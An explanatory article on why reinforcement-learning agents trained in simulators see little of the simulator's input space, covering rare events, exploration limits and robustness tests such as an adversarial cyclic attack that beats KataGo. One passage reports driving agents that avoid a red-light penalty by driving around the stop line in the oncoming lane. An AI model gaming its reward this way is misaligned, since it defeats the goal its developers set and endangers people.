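# Why agents trained in simulators meet only a small part of what the simulator can generate, and how the rest can be explored and tested

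## What is a simulator's input space, and what would it mean to cover it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This is slow and sometimes dangerous in the physical world, so developers often do most of the training in a simulator, a program that computes what happens next when the agent acts. Many robots learned to walk this way. A simulator can usually generate far more situations than an agent meets in training, so an agent that does well throughout training may still fail in a situation that its developers could have simulated but never did.

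Before we can say how much of a simulator the training has covered, we have to define what there is to cover. This is easier to do for a small example than for a robot.

### A mouse in a maze

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The maze is a grid of 13 by 13 squares. Some squares hold walls, one holds the mouse and another holds the cheese. The state is the whole arrangement at a given moment. At each step the mouse takes one of four actions: up, left, down or right. A move into a wall leaves the mouse in place. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses an action given the state, and here it is a neural network. The only reward is 1, for reaching the cheese. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the mouse reaches the cheese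 or 128 steps have passed.

Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, 0.999 in this experiment, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step d has a return of 0.999^(d−1). The return is about 0.98 for a mouse that needs 20 steps, 0.91 for one that needs 100, and zero for one that never arrives, so the best policy follows a shortest path.

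### What goes into the simulator

Four things determine how a simulated episode unfolds. The configuration is whatever the simulator needs before the first step: here the wall layout, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square. Then come random events, such as a gust of wind or a noisy sensor reading, and the behaviour of any other agents, such as the enemies in a video game or the other cars on a road. The last input is the agent's own actions. In symbols, the simulator is a function f that computes the next state s′ from the current one:

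s′ = f(s, θ, w, b, a)

where θ is the configuration, w the random events, b the other agents' behaviour and a the agent's action. Anyone who fixes all four inputs fixes the episode down to its last step. The input space is the set of all the combinations the simulator accepts. In the maze, chance and other agents play no part once the episode has begun, which is why it makes a convenient example.

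The same division appears in working code. Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for such environments, has two main commands (*Gymnasium*, 2024). "Reset" puts the environment in a starting state, and "step" carries out one action and is the only way to move the simulation forward. In the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "reset" also accepts a seed, which fixes the random numbers, and a set of options, which can name a particular scenario.

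The usual mathematical description of a single environment is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) leaves part of this description open by adding a set Θ of free parameters. The resulting underspecified decision process becomes a complete environment only when somebody picks a value θ from Θ. Papers on games call that complete environment a level, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares the underspecified process to a level editor. In the maze, θ sets the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese, while the rules of movement and the reward stay the same. In a physics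 simulator, θ might hold friction coefficients, an example from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022).

Dennis and colleagues also let θ change at every time step, for example to apply extra forces to a simulated robot as it moves. A tester who wants to control the random events or the other agents can therefore include them in θ too.

Training needs one more object, a probability distribution Λ over the configurations. This is the training distribution. What standard training maximises is the average return under it,

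V(π; Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) · V(π; θ), summed over all θ,

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in configuration θ. A configuration with a tiny weight Λ(θ) adds a tiny amount to this sum, however badly the agent does there.

The size of a simulator's input space depends partly on what its programmers chose to expose. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained on Amidar, an Atari game in which a player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agents always started from the same position, and no sequence of moves from there leads to, say, an opening board with one line already filled in. The researchers wrote their own version of the game, in which they could set the board, the characters' positions and the enemies' movements. The rules hardly changed, but the researchers could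 now test agents in many situations that could not be reached from the original start.

### What it can generate, what training draws, what the agent reaches

We can quantify the gap in the maze. A situation is one complete arrangement of the walls, the cheese and the mouse on the grid. Because the mouse may start on any open square, every situation is also a possible starting configuration, so we can count both in the same unit.

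The simulator can generate about 5 × 10^54 of these pictures. The cheese can be on any of 169 squares and the mouse on any of the other 168, and each of the remaining 167 squares either holds a wall or does not, which gives 169 × 168 × 2^167 combinations. Some can't be solved because walls seal off the cheese, so failing on them doesn't count against a policy.

The training distribution draws from a much smaller set. In one version of the experiment, the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, which leaves one picture in 169. Even within that fraction, most mazes have a similar number of walls, because the generator puts a wall on each free square with a probability of 25%. A typical maze has around 42 walls, and one with none or 120 is possible but will not turn up. Dennis and colleagues point out that randomly placed obstacles are unlikely to form walls at all, so neat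 corridors will not turn up either.

The agent then reaches only some of what the drawn mazes contain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse for 200 million steps, with one picture per step, so it saw at most 200 million pictures, including repeats. Which ones it saw depended on its policy. An untrained mouse wanders through much of the maze, while a trained one heads straight for the cheese. A 12-step route covers 13 of the about 125 open squares.

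*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary training doesn't push an agent to explore more widely. To get a high return in one fixed environment, the agent only needs to act well in the states that the best policy passes through, and learning what to do elsewhere doesn't raise that return. The paper defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with non-zero probability from the configurations used in training. A more curious mouse would therefore see more squares of its training mazes, but it cannot move a wall, so all other layouts stay unreachable until someone adds them to the training set. Witty and colleagues similarly divide states into those an agent's own policy visits, those only another policy would visit, and those no policy can reach. They count a state as visited or reachable only if its probability exceeds a small threshold,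 which is sensible because almost any state has a probability above zero.

### Never drawn, and drawn too rarely

That threshold combines two different problems. If a configuration (or a kind of configuration) has probability p and training draws N configurations, the expected number of draws is N × p. The maze experiment ran 256 mazes at a time for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. Standard training draws a fresh batch of mazes for every round, which makes N roughly 1.6 million. When p is zero, or so small that N × p is far below one, the agent has no experience of the configuration, and its behaviour there depends on how its network generalises.

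The other problem is that an agent can fail to learn from rare cases even when they are drawn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at random in a share of the training mazes, and varied that share from one in 100,000 to one in ten. At one in 100, the mouse would have trained on about 16,000 such mazes. Under standard training it still did poorly on them, because it had learned to run to the corner, and it became reliable only when the share reached about one in ten. The weighted sum above explains why. No return in this maze exceeds 1, so at a share of one in 100, failing in every one of these mazes lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore leave the failure in place.

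The threshold depends on the task. In a variant where the mouse has to tell the cheese from a dish, one in 100 was enough instead of one in ten. The threshold presumably also depends on how long and how well the training optimises, so nobody can determine it from the training distribution alone.

Drawing the rare mazes more often can fix the second problem but not the first. In the first case, the generator can't produce the missing mazes at all, so the developer has to widen it. In robotics, *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that a range of simulated settings that includes the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. Reporting only the range doesn't show whether the agent practised near the true value.

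### A perfect simulator would have the same problem

Poor coverage of a simulator's input space is easy to confuse with a better-known problem, which is that simulators only approximate reality. Real joints flex, battery voltage drops under load, and friction varies with speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and splits most of it into a dynamics part and a perception part. The dynamics part is the average difference between the next states the simulator predicts and those that actually follow, given states and actions as they occur in the real world. The perception part is the equivalent measure for sensor readings.

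Even if both parts are zero, the mouse that trained only with the cheese in the corner will miss it when the cheese is elsewhere. This happens inside the simulator too, where a mismatch with reality can't be the cause, so the developers could have seen it before releasing the mouse.

Training on too few of a simulator's configurations is a different problem from using an inaccurate simulator, but people often group the two. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on a robot hand that learns to grasp in simulation, lists objects with shapes, masses and frictions not seen in training as a gap between simulation and reality, alongside camera errors and the quirks of electric motors. Both problems can make a robot drop objects, and training on varied settings can help with both. But improving the physics won't add configurations missing from training, and if the simulator leaves out an effect entirely,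 sampling more configurations won't produce it.

Rebuilding the failed situation in the simulator and running the agent again is a fairly simple test that can show whether the simulator or the training is at fault. *Physical AI* gives an imagined example of robots that open office drawers. At one site the pulls keep stalling. Engineers reconstruct the scene, and the simulated robot opens the drawer without trouble, which suggests that the simulated drawer is wrong. It turns out to lack the damper and catch of the real one. If the simulated robot had stalled too, the engineers would have suspected that the training was at fault or that nobody could open the drawer.

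### What covering could mean

Covering the input space cannot mean drawing every configuration. *PACE* (2026) notes that the set of parameters may be continuous, and even the finite maze has far too many layouts to draw. Drawing them all is also unnecessary, because moving a wall in a part of the maze where the mouse has no reason to go leaves the right moves unchanged, and a mouse that has properly learned to find its way will cope with layouts it has never seen.

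Measuring coverage means sorting configurations into kinds and counting how many kinds the training or testing has sampled. The result depends largely on how the configurations are sorted. For example, in a run of 1.6 million mazes where the cheese may be anywhere, sorting by the cheese's position gives 169 kinds, each with more than 9,000 mazes. Sorting by the positions of both the cheese and the mouse gives 28,392 kinds, with about 55 mazes each. Sorting by complete layout gives so many kinds that the run covers only a tiny fraction of them.

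A sensible way to sort environments is by what changes the correct behaviour, though that can be hard to see from the simulator's settings. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The door blocks the only route to the goal in a very small subset of mazes, which are potentially the hardest to learn. A developer could sample every door position and every key position many times, and report full coverage of both, but still have trained the agent on hardly any mazes where it needs the key.

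## Why does training reach so little of what the simulator can generate?

The trouble in that maze came from combinations of key and door positions. A developer can easily try every position of each one separately, but every new setting multiplies the number of combinations.

### Too many combinations

Suppose a driving simulator has 63 settings with two values each, such as whether the road is wet or dry and whether or not a parked van hides the crossing. That makes 2^63, or about 9.2 × 10^18, combinations. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents in a very fast simulator called Gigaflow, where a full training run takes just over a trillion steps. If every step used a new combination, the run would cover only about one in nine million of them. At Gigaflow's rate of 4.4 billion steps an hour, trying them all would take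 about 240,000 years. Doubling the simulator's speed would allow only one more two-valued setting to be covered in the same time.

Real simulators can have dozens of settings. The tasks in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) include a parking task with 24 parameters and another task with 47, all continuous. Taking just ten values for each of the 47 gives 10^47 combinations. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator with eight generators of scripted road users and obstacles, such as jaywalking pedestrians and construction zones. A scene can use any subset of the eight, so there are 256 possible mixtures, not counting differences in the map or the sizes of the cars.

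Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the standard result that finding the optimum of a function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations if all we know about the function is that it changes no faster than some fixed rate.

With this many combinations, an agent has to generalise to nearly every situation it meets, and training will not include any particular combination unless something makes it likely. The agent won't necessarily fail, since many combinations call for the same behaviour. Liu and Feng point out that deep reinforcement learning has reached superhuman level in games with enormous numbers of positions.

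### Rare events that never come up

If a hazard arises only when 20 of the two-valued settings line up, and each is as likely as a coin toss, its probability is 2^−20, or just under one in a million. The chance that an event of probability p is absent from N independent episodes is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

when p is small. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand for 300,000 episodes. In a run of that length, a one-in-a-million event fails to appear with a probability of exp(−0.3), or about 74%. For a 95% chance of at least one appearance, the run would need about 3 million episodes.

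An agent can meet rare hazards quite often and still miss most kinds of them. If a simulator can generate a thousand different hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an episode, then 300,000 episodes will contain about 300 hazardous ones. About 740 of the thousand hazards will never appear, though the developers might reasonably believe that their agent has had practice with rare events.

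### Situations the designers left out

For many situations, p is exactly zero because a default range or a fixed starting point excludes them. The humanoid in Uesato and colleagues' study starts every episode standing, so no episode begins with it on the ground.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) list such choices in unusual detail. They trained driving agents for the Estonian city of Tartu, on a map with 436 km of lanes. Each episode lasts at most 40 seconds and takes place in an area of 200 by 200 metres with 32 agents, at least 15 metres apart. Nine in ten agents start at a low speed, in line with their lane, and the rest start parked. The coefficient of friction lies between 0.7 and 1.3, far above that of an icy road. Each choice is sensible, but together they rule out most of what the simulator could produce. High-speed traffic,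 for example, can arise only after the agents have sped up.

One of the ranges was crucial. The researchers multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which the agent could not observe. Without this variation, the agents steered too much or too little in CARLA, another driving simulator with more complicated vehicle physics, and made no meaningful progress.

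Even with the variation, the agents got stuck in 17% of the CARLA test scenarios. Some stopped halfway through a tight turn although they had room to finish it. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the Tartu map had no turns like these. They attribute other failures to the reward. The simulated stop line at a traffic light crosses only the lane entering the junction. Some agents learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane, which more varied roads would not necessarily have prevented.

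Gigaflow's designers also restricted the range of situations sampled in training. Its agents train on eight base maps with 136 km of road in total, and the simulator randomly stretches, shears and flips these maps. Wu and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that Gigaflow leaves out construction zones, groups of crashed cars and jaywalkers.

### Where the agent's own actions lead

Even in the configurations that training draws, the agent learns only about the places its actions take it. For example, a corridor might have 20 pairs of doors. One door in each pair leads on and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is 1, at the far end. An untrained agent that picks doors at random gets there with a probability of 2^−20, or about once in a million attempts. There is about a 75% chance that its first 300,000 attempts will all fail. Every configuration already includes the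 far end, so drawing more corridors of the same kind does not make the agent more likely to reach it on any given attempt.

Many deep reinforcement learning systems, including Gigaflow, use policy-gradient methods. These estimate how much the average return would change with a small change in each of the policy's parameters (the gradient), and adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the return. In the corridor, the average return (without discounting) is the product of the 20 probabilities of picking the right door. When each probability is one half, the policy almost always fails, but the gradient is nearly zero because the slope with respect to any one probability is only 2^−19, or about two in a million.

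Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out when a small gradient does mean that a policy is close to the best one. Their condition depends on the distribution mismatch coefficient,

D = max over s of d*(s) / μ(s).

Here μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in state s. The numerator d*(s) is the share of its time that the best policy spends in s, with later steps counting for less according to the discount factor γ. D is therefore the largest factor by which the training starts under-represent any state that the best policy uses. For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, the result is

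V* − V ≤ D/(1 − γ) × G,

where the left side is the policy's shortfall from the best possible return, and G is the largest improvement that the gradient indicates for any change of policy. When D is small and the gradient has almost vanished, the policy must be good. When D is infinite, the inequality puts no limit on the shortfall.

In the corridor, again without discounting, the best policy spends a twentieth of its time at each pair of doors. If every episode starts at the first pair, μ is zero at the other 19, so D is infinite. If 1% of episodes start at one of the other 19, chosen at random, D is 95. If episodes start at all 20 pairs equally often, D is 1, and even a random agent reaches the end in about one of every 20 episodes.

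The size of D also affects how long training takes. For the simplest method that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the number of steps in the guarantee grows with D², so making D ten times larger means a hundred times as many steps. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that D is finite only if the training starts include every state that matters, and that with uniform starts it is at most the number of states. That limit is small for 20 pairs of doors, but in the mouse's maze it would be about 5 × 10^54.

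A better proof apparently could not remove this dependence on D for ordinary policy gradients. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of states, much like the corridor, in which the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain while the policy is still far from optimal. This happens even when the gradient is computed exactly.

Other methods can do better. An agent that remembers which doors have failed needs at most 21 attempts, because it makes at most one mistake at each pair. Agarwal and colleagues note that exploration algorithms also solve their chain efficiently, although their guarantees apply to tasks small enough to list every state in a table. They also analyse the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update so that rarely visited states count as much as the others. Its guarantee doesn't contain D, but the proof assumes exact gradients, which requires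 knowing how good each action is even in states the agent rarely reaches. When a policy of limited flexibility has to approximate those values, D reappears in the error bound.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also shows this effect in experiments on Racetrack, a task in which a car has to cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. On one map, the car always started in one of two cells. Counts of how often training used the states in each cell showed that deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, had not explored the map sufficiently. The trained agent reached the goal with a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.74 for an agent whose training also restarted from selected states it had visited before.

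An agent's early behaviour can make this worse. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) warns that agents trained on their own experience easily reinforce behaviour that is only locally optimal. Once an agent has found a passable route, most of its new data comes from that route.

### Rare situations carry little weight

When a rare situation does turn up, it adds little to the average return, like the mazes with randomly placed cheese. The same weights apply to the gradient,

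∇V(π; Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) · ∇V(π; θ),

so a configuration with a weight of one in a million has a millionth of the influence it would have if training drew nothing else.

This matters most when rare and common situations call for different behaviour. Suppose that driving a little more slowly avoids a crash, with a penalty of 1,000, in one episode in a million, but reduces the reward by 0.01 in every episode through lost time. If the agent can't tell in advance which episodes are dangerous, slowing down gains 0.001 per episode on average and loses 0.01, so even a perfectly trained agent will drive at the faster speed.

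Training also has to estimate the gradient from a limited batch of episodes, and the ordinary episodes add noise to that estimate. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call the resulting problem the curse of rarity: in an environment with many variables, safety-critical events are so rare that most of the data contains very little information about them. They distinguish it from the curse of dimensionality, which concerns the number of possible situations, though driving has both problems.

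Liu and Feng's central theorem compares two estimates of the gradient. One uses the whole batch, and the other replaces the contributions of ordinary episodes with zero. Both estimates are correct on average if those contributions average out to zero. But the variance of the whole-batch estimate is at least 1/p times that of the other, where p is the frequency of critical events. For one-in-a-million events, that is a factor of a million. This factor also depends on individual contributions to the gradient being about as large in ordinary episodes as in critical ones. They expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

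Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold fall in frequency makes the factor only ten times larger. Under the same assumptions, the number of episodes needed rises faster. When critical events become ten times rarer, the true gradient becomes ten times smaller, while the noise from ordinary episodes stays about the same. Measuring the gradient to the same relative accuracy then takes about 100 times as many episodes. Leaving the ordinary episodes out of the estimate reduces this to about ten times as many, because the critical ones still have to occur.

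Leaving them out requires knowing which ones they are. Liu and Feng explain in their 2022 version that a collection of crashes isn't enough, because the agent also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

Gigaflow uses a rough automatic filter to choose which samples to train on. As training progresses, ordinary driving, such as going straight between junctions, makes up most of the data, and the network predicts the outcome so well that it has almost nothing left to learn from it. The filter therefore discards up to 80% of the samples and keeps those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than predicted. This makes learning faster but doesn't make rare events appear more often, because the simulator has already generated the samples that the filter discards.

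### Success removes the evidence

The better an agent gets, the fewer failures it has to learn from. An agent that crashes once in 100 episodes will crash about 100 times in a batch of 10,000. When it crashes only once in 100,000 episodes, nine out of ten such batches contain no crashes. The humanoid trained by Uesato and colleagues eventually fell only once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, another run as long as its training would have contained about three falls.

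The same arithmetic applies to driving. In a test with cautious simulated drivers, Gigaflow's agents travelled on average more than 3 million km between incidents. At that rate, an hour of simulation, which covers 7.2 million km in 4.4 billion steps, would contain at most two or three incidents. Training runs contain more incidents because they include reckless drivers and noisier controls.

Training corrects common failures on its own. If an agent gets worse at junctions, crashes at junctions reappear in its training data. But training may end before it corrects a failure that occurs once in a million episodes.

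Liu and Feng make this feedback part of the curse of rarity. The argument is strong for data from real roads, where they estimate that self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would cover about 10^8 miles per fatality. It is weaker in a simulator, because the developer can put a jaywalker in every episode. It still applies to failures that nobody has identified, since nobody knows which settings would make them more common. Liu and Feng also mention that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, which counts against treating rarity as an absolute barrier. An agent that generalised as well as people do would need far fewer examples of each hazard.

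### What more computing power can change

More computing power mainly allows more episodes, which help when the missing events are reasonably likely to appear. With 3 million episodes instead of 300,000, training would miss about 50 of the thousand hazards instead of 740. More episodes help much less in the corridor, where a thousand times as many attempts would get the agent through only ten more pairs of doors.

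Gigaflow provides the best evidence that longer training alone helps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested its agents on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 10^8 steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10^10, cars from the leftmost lane sometimes merged, and after 10^11 all of them merged reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took 10^12 steps. The full run covered 1.6 billion km and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the stated price of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000.

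The researchers set up these two scenes as tests, and training included no hand-designed scenarios. The agents still learned to handle both, and they also drove well on maps of real cities. A likely reason is that every other car was also a learning agent with its own random destination and driving style, so the traffic kept producing new situations on the same few roads. More computing power would probably help less in a simulator without such a source of variety.

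The content of the extra episodes and the choice of network also matter. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks on the same hardware for about the same time. The faster network trained on 630 years of simulated driving and the slower one on 57 years. But on one set of CARLA test routes, the faster network completed only 56% of the distance, compared with 84% for the slower one.

If training has zero probability of drawing a situation, someone has to widen the range it draws from, which can have a large effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained on 10 maps without human data caused a collision in 42.8% of tests among rule-based traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000, so by then a shortage of maps was probably no longer the main cause of these collisions.

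Wu and colleagues widened the range of training situations by adding new kinds of scenes instead of new roads. They trained their agents among traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, then tested them on a benchmark of such situations. Their agent scored 70.87 out of 100, while an earlier agent trained with the same basic algorithm had scored 42.1. The two systems differ in other ways, so the added scenes may not explain the whole difference. The new agent scored 94.19 on a benchmark of ordinary driving, where Gigaflow had scored 93.8.

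## How do agents behave in situations that training rarely reached?

An agent can sometimes cope with a situation it has never met, as Gigaflow's cars did when several lanes merged into one. Researchers test how far this ability extends by putting trained agents into unfamiliar situations and comparing the results with those from ordinary ones.

### One filled line in Amidar

The Amidar agents that Witty and colleagues tested in 2018 failed after very small changes to the game. The board has 88 line segments, and the player scores by crossing each one for the first time. The game ends when an enemy touches the player. The agents were deep Q-networks, which took the last four frames of the game as input, estimated the future reward of each possible move and chose the move with the highest estimate. Their reward levelled off after about 50 million moves during training. The enemies followed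 the same timetable in every game, so an agent could do well by repeating a route that had worked before.

In one example, the researchers filled in a single segment before the game began. This left the agent slightly less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth of the usual amount. They then tested five kinds of change, each made at random rather than chosen to make the agent fail. They also trained a separate agent on each kind of change to check that the altered games were still playable.

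| Change before the game starts | Size of the change | Reward of an agent trained with the change, relative to the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Line added | one vertical segment | 94% |
| Player moved | a random free square, not next to an enemy | 90% |
| Lines filled in | one to four segments | 77% |
| Enemy moved | one enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Enemies removed | one to four of the five | 14% |

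The original agent did worst when lines were already filled in or the player started somewhere else. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment. These boards were not much harder than the original, since agents trained on them earned 77% and 90% of the usual reward. The agent trained with enemies removed scored oddly low, given that fewer enemies should make the game easier. Its training probably went badly, so its score is a poor measure of how hard those games were.

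The network's own estimates did not reveal the problem. Its errors in predicting reward were small in the original game and about as often too high as too low, but on the altered boards it consistently predicted more reward than it got.

Longer training did not help, and agents saved before their reward levelled off did slightly better on the altered boards. More varied training helped most. An agent that began every training game with 50 random moves collected almost twice as much reward on the altered boards as the original agent. The improvement was similar when it took over games that people had started, so the original agent's weakness extended to positions that come up in normal play.

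Amidar is an extreme case because every training game started from the same position. If an agent has trained on varied positions against a strong opponent, it should be much harder to find situations where it fails.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose the Go program KataGo for this reason. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through ways the game might continue. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines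 4,096 positions per move.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. During training it could query KataGo's network about any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new one against the patched program, and it discovered what is now called the cyclic attack. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game:

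1. The adversary opens with weak moves. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead, meaning that KataGo should be able to capture it. Elsewhere the adversary stays near the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo's stones close in around the small group and link up into a ring.
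4. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo could easily save its stones at any point. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move.
5. At move 189, the adversary closes the last way out. KataGo loses the whole ring, and with it the game.

In such games, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

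The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence.

People can use the attack too. The team's expert learned it from the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost certainly win. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The adversary itself plays at a beginner's level and lost to a novice on the team.

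### Why self-play did not prepare KataGo

Self-play can in principle reach practically any legal Go position, so KataGo could have practised against this attack. There was also some theoretical reason to expect it to be safe, because some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play also tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because the program plays against a copy of itself that exploits them.

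Go has about 10^172 possible positions, but self-play mostly visits those that two strong players would reach. The cyclic attack starts with moves that put the attacker far behind, so a strong player has no reason to try it unless it expects its opponent to blunder badly later. The copy of itself that KataGo trained against probably didn't expect this, because it misjudged rings in the same way. As long as neither side attacked rings, training produced little evidence that they were vulnerable.

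David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by changing the colour of one stone in a position to break the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Later training on ring positions made the attack harder but did not stop it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), an adversary still won 56% of games against a retrained KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

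### Unfamiliar ground and unfamiliar drivers

More recent experiments have found similar weaknesses in simulated robots. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) tested controllers for the two-legged robot Cassie and the four-legged ANYmal. The controllers had trained on hand-designed terrain such as stairs, slopes and scattered obstacles. The test terrain was made of eight overlapping mounds and hollows, each up to 25 cm high or deep. Some of it was random, with every mound and hollow at the maximum size. The rest came from an algorithm that searched for terrain on which the robots did badly in different ways. Each robot tried to cross each test terrain 20 times, and an attempt failed if the robot's body hit something.

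| Test terrain | Failures, Cassie | Failures, ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Random, steep | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Found by the search | 25.7% | 40.2% |

The true failure rates may be higher, because a robot that got stuck without hitting its body counted as a success. Cassie failed 24 times as often on random terrain as on hand-designed terrain, even though nobody had selected the random terrain for causing trouble. The search also found more specific problems, such as Cassie repeatedly turning towards one side on narrow platforms of one particular width. The researchers had not expected this and might never have noticed it on stairs and slopes.

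A self-driving car can encounter other drivers who behave unlike those it trained with. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents through self-play for 10^11 steps, then tested them in 1,000 difficult scenes taken from recordings of real traffic. When self-play agents also drove the other cars, the agent under test caused almost no collisions. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple set of rules for staying in lane and keeping a distance, the collision rate was about ten times higher, and it did not fall steadily during training. The simulator could have included these rule-based cars in training too.

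Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the agents had overfitted to drivers like themselves. They are probably right, but their results suggest that traffic made up of self-play agents is also easier for any planner to drive in. On a 100-point scale that combines safety, reaching the goal and driving style, the self-play agent's score fell 24%, from 59.5 among other self-play agents to 45.1 among rule-based cars. The score of a planner that used only hand-written rules, and so had no training partners to overfit to, fell 18%, from 29.2 to 24.1.

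### Are these situations too artificial to matter?

A common objection is that such tests use situations that would never arise in practice, and that developers have little reason to care if an agent fails only in those. Nobody playing the original Amidar starts with a line already filled in. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues admit that some of their terrain is unrealistic and that they can't guarantee the robot can cross it. Ring-shaped groups hardly ever occur in ordinary games of Go.

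The objection is weakest when somebody benefits from the failure. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they published the attack, yet other people were soon using it to win. Rings were rare in ordinary games, but KataGo's developers could infer little from that about how often it would face them once players knew the trick.

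In the driving study, the traffic the agent trained with was arguably more artificial than the traffic it was tested with. Distelzweig and colleagues used a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving. In the difficult scenes, real recorded traffic scored 0.80, while the rule-based cars used in the test scored 0.67, slightly more than the 0.64 of the self-play agents used in training. Rejecting the test because the rule-based cars are unrealistic would therefore mean rejecting the training traffic for the same reason.

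The objection has more force for the robots. A robot that inspects rubble might well encounter terrain like that found by the search, but one that works in a warehouse probably won't. Further training on this terrain reduced Cassie's failures on other terrain of the same kind to 4.3% and ANYmal's to 8.6%. Most of the failures were therefore avoidable, but that doesn't make the terrain realistic.

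The objection is right that an operator can't predict how often ANYmal will fail at work from its 40.2% failure rate on terrain chosen to be difficult. The failure rate at work also depends on how often the robot meets such terrain. But the tests do show that high scores on familiar terrain don't rule out serious weaknesses.

### Lack of skill or the wrong goal?

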